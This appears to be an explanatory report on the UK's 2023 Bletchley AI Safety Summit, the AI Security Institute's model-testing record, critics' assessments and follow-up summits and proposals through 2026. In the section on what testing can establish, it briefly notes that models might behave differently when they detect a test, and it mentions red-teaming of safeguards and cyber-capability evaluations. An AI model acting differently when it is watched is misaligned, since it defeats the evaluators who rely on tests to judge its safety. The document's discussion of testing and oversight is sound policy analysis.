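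Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the June promise, "if at all". The clearest difference is the number of participants, since the June promise involved only three companies and the UK.

### The institute's testing record

In February 2024, companies wanted to know how long the institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). They also urged the institute to work faster. Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed that governments should test models before release, and the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said testing was under way and the government expected companies to deal with any risks before launch.

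*Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the requested pre-release access to their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to a model, and could not examine its training data. The AI Safety Institute's first test results, published in May, covered models that were already public, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

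Access then improved. *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. TIME found in January 2025 that it had tested at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So each of the three companies from the Downing Street meeting had submitted at least one model. Two people familiar with the Gemini test told TIME that the institute had found no significant new risks.

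The institute used three main methods. It ran automated tests that used hundreds of questions to quickly estimate a model's abilities. Specialists in particular threats examined the model in more depth. In controlled trials, the institute measured whether people did better at potentially harmful tasks with help from AI.

The AI Security Institute's most prominent test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Six days after the announcement, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported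 a clear improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected system.

### What testing can establish

Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting dangerous help from it, but if they fail, the model may be safe or they may have lacked the time, skill or access to find the problem. The institute therefore looks for dangers but does not certify safety. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could probably be done only inside the companies.

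The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that a company may change a model after the test, or build it into a product that behaves differently, so a result for one version may reveal little about what the public eventually uses. Models might also behave differently when they detect a test, a possibility the AI Security Institute is studying.

The institute often does not publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people do it, but secrecy also makes the effect of testing hard for outsiders to judge. Xander Davies, who leads a team at the institute that tries to break through models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back. This is useful first-hand evidence, but he has a stake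 in the programme.

### Dependence on the companies and Washington

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

The institute's access to new models came into doubt that autumn. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not be able to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, citing The Telegraph, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American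 models. A company's consent to testing may therefore not be enough if its own government objects.

The next day the AI Security Institute set out its priorities for better safety practices in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards.

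## What do Rajkumar and others say the summit achieved?

Rajkumar does not appear to have published an assessment of the summit. In his leaving statement of August 2024, which UKTN printed, he wrote only that there was "lots left to do" and that he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI". He has since helped to draft the EU's code of practice, and he co-wrote the paper *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* with Reuel, Bucknall and others, but neither document is about the summit. People who organised the summit, attended it or felt shut out of it have said much more about it.

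### The favourable case

Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Clifford was more modest. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the following week that, in the summer, the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He thought the other results, which were the Declaration, the scientific report, the agreement on testing and the promise of two more summits, were near the upper end of their hopes. He valued the later summits because they gave governments fixed dates to check their progress.

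Clifford was judging his own work, but Gill, at the Institute for Government, reached almost the same view. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier, these announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he considered the aims narrow and suspected that British influence had already peaked. Other countries would host the next summits, most of the leading companies were American, and commerce and technology were driving AI more than politics was.

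Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he compared AI with the internet, which engineers had built without planning for deliberate abuse. Governments and companies had held no similar meeting about the internet, he argued, and the public now suffers cyberattacks as a result. Martin replied to those who wanted a better summit that the alternative was no summit, since the UK had not competed with anyone to host it. His argument has some support in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, which says a House of Lords committee raised the idea of a UK-led international summit in 2018, five years before one took place. Martin thought the word "summit" was a mistake because it led people to expect a binding text. He saw Bletchley as more of a conference, whose main product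 was a group of policymakers who would go on meeting.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, praised the summit most warmly. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called it "a major diplomatic breakthrough". He valued the contacts between ministers, many of whom were the first in their countries to hold a digital post, and credited the summit with getting others to act sooner. Around the same time, the White House issued an executive order on AI, the G7 released a draft code of conduct for developers, and the United Nations appointed a panel of experts.

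Two facts weaken this account. Carnegie's staff had advised the UK on the summit and argued for the scientific panel and testing before release, so Cuéllar was partly praising his own organisation's ideas. He also wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had joined the testing commitment, but they had agreed only to the Declaration and are not listed in the published statement on testing.

### Who was missing

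On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation also signed. Cantwell-Corn (2023) quoted the letter at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

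The signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building the systems helped to shape the rules. They wanted those communities to have an "equal seat at the table". They also thought the agenda gave too much attention to remote dangers when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or being unfairly assessed for a loan because of their postcode.

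The government had several answers about attendance. Clifford had explained earlier in October that the small venue limited the summit to 100 people, according to Verdict. The day after the letter, the UK government updated its summary of the pre-summit consultations. It counted 24 events, most with a minister present, and said hundreds of people and organisations had taken part. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside Clifford, said that civil society groups had attended the summit itself and that the government had published their names.

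These replies show that the government listened to outsiders, but they do not meet the demand for an equal seat. People at the preparatory events could offer opinions to officials but could not question the companies or other governments at Bletchley.

*King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (King's College London, 2023) records divided opinions. Raquel Iniesta, who works on statistical learning in medicine, thought the summit had exceeded expectations for a first meeting. Steven Jiawei Hai wanted more developing countries to attend, and noted that start-ups and small firms had been absent from the detailed discussions. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, suspected AI companies of exaggerating the abilities and dangers of their products so that governments would think only the companies could manage them.

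Martin also worried that large companies might end up with rules that protected them from competitors, but he thought governments could make no progress without the firms investing billions in the technology. That is a good reason to invite the companies, but it doesn't justify leaving out their critics.

### Whether the agenda was too narrow

Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also said the organisers had not ignored bias. In one of the opening demonstrations, a model gave less ambitious advice to people who appeared to be working class. Mian called the split between people worried about present harm and those worried about extinction "massively oversold".

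Martin favoured the summit but had some sympathy with the critics on this point. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that talk of extinction would divert effort in the same way.

The disagreement was largely about whether anyone else was dealing with the present harms. Mian told MPs that existing regulators could handle them with the powers they had, and that the gap was in the safety of the most advanced models. If so, a narrow summit was a sensible use of limited time. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise noted how precisely the UK had defined the scope, and called the summit a "substantive contribution" to global AI governance.

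Greg Clark, the committee's chair, doubted that the gap was confined to advanced models. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms, but Clark said it had produced only six reports in more than a year. The United States was preparing detailed requirements for how its agencies used AI in areas such as policing, immigration and housing.

At least one of the summit's subjects, the misuse of AI, now looks less remote. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His statement supports the decision to discuss misuse in 2023, but it does not settle how much time the summit should have given to loss of control.

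### Whether voluntary agreements change anything

Even Martin called the agreements "relatively thin on detail". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the lack of steps towards regulation. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, one academic commented, "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress." The same academic thought the American executive order was much more successful and that the UK should start by regulating AI at home. Mercedes Bunz of King's said the Declaration reminded companies of their responsibility but gave them no framework to follow, so British businesses would end up using other countries' rules.

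Clifford replied that the Declaration had to stay fairly general to find common ground with China. He put more weight on the testing agreement. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he considered responsible, but the company had no serious competitor at the time. There would be strong commercial pressure to release the next model early. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst threats to national security. Clifford conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away" from the agreement the next day, but believed they had entered it in good faith.

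Events since then support both sides. Companies published safety policies and let the institute test several models before release. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. DSIT's discussion paper had described this pressure. Voluntary promises seem to work best when companies give up little by keeping them, which makes them least reliable in the situations that most worried the summit's organisers.

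The American alternative was not secure either. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Whether China should have come

Martin accepted that China's misuse of surveillance technology was a legitimate concern. But he argued that rules could not be called global without China's agreement, and that excluding the country would not slow its development of AI. Gill thought Sunak had survived the controversy, helped by Musk, who called China's involvement "essential".

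Clifford did not expect the invitation to lead to joint testing. China and the UK did not cooperate broadly on security, so he thought it unlikely that Chinese models would ever come under the same testing regime. But he hoped that technical standards might converge, and he told MPs that China already controlled its AI companies more strictly than Western countries did, partly for political reasons.

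On those modest terms, inviting China was probably right. China supported the Declaration and the scientific report, and the UK kept China out of the session on testing, where the security objections were strongest. The summit's supporters offered no evidence on whether China's presence changed how Chinese companies develop AI.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024 was the most direct follow-up to Bletchley. Donelan had asked companies for safety policies, and in Seoul a larger group of companies promised to provide them, though by METR's count not all had done so by the end of 2025.

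The scientific report has also lasted. Clifford compared it with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. Aaron Bell, an MP, worried that it would be out of date as soon as 28 countries had agreed it. Clifford answered that this was why the next summit would come after six months rather than a year. The report became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked it to the series of summits from Bletchley to New Delhi. Its survival shows that governments still want a shared account of the evidence, but because the report makes no policy recommendations, it cannot show that they act on that evidence.

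The series changed direction at its third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Clifford had said that South Korea and France agreed to host on the basis that theirs would be AI safety summits, but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the summit had abandoned Bletchley's caution for "boosterism" and revealed "deep fractures" between countries. According to the EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, 58 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and the UK, which had started the series, did not.

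The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, according to a note on Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its central task was still testing models. But Clifford and Mian had cited its work on bias when they answered critics of the summit's agenda, so the change made their answer much weaker.

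India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with people, planet and progress as its themes. Martin had predicted in 2023 that India, Nigeria and Brazil would not simply go along with an Anglo-American discussion. Bletchley had started a lasting series of meetings, but the UK could not keep other hosts focused on safety.

### The proposals of 2026

Sunak has continued to defend government testing. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview that The Star carried in May 2026, repeating a phrase from his closing press conference at Bletchley. The same article described the institute as a blueprint for other governments and reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules similar to the British approach. This suggests that the idea has spread, but American officials may have reached it independently, especially as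 the models themselves had become more alarming.

In September, Burnham said he would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a new global AI deal, and presented Britain as an impartial mediator, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he set out the principle behind the deal, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

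Burnham has therefore returned to Sunak's idea of Britain as a convener, and has given loss of control more prominence than the Declaration did. Bletchley may have made this easier by making the subject part of diplomacy and leaving the UK with an expert institute. But recent progress in AI could be enough to explain the new urgency, even without the summit. According to The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute now warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

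The complaint about domestic law persists. In 2023 the committee's MPs asked why the government had not introduced an AI bill, and Mian answered that there was no evidence yet that regulators lacked the powers they needed. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government still puts international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.
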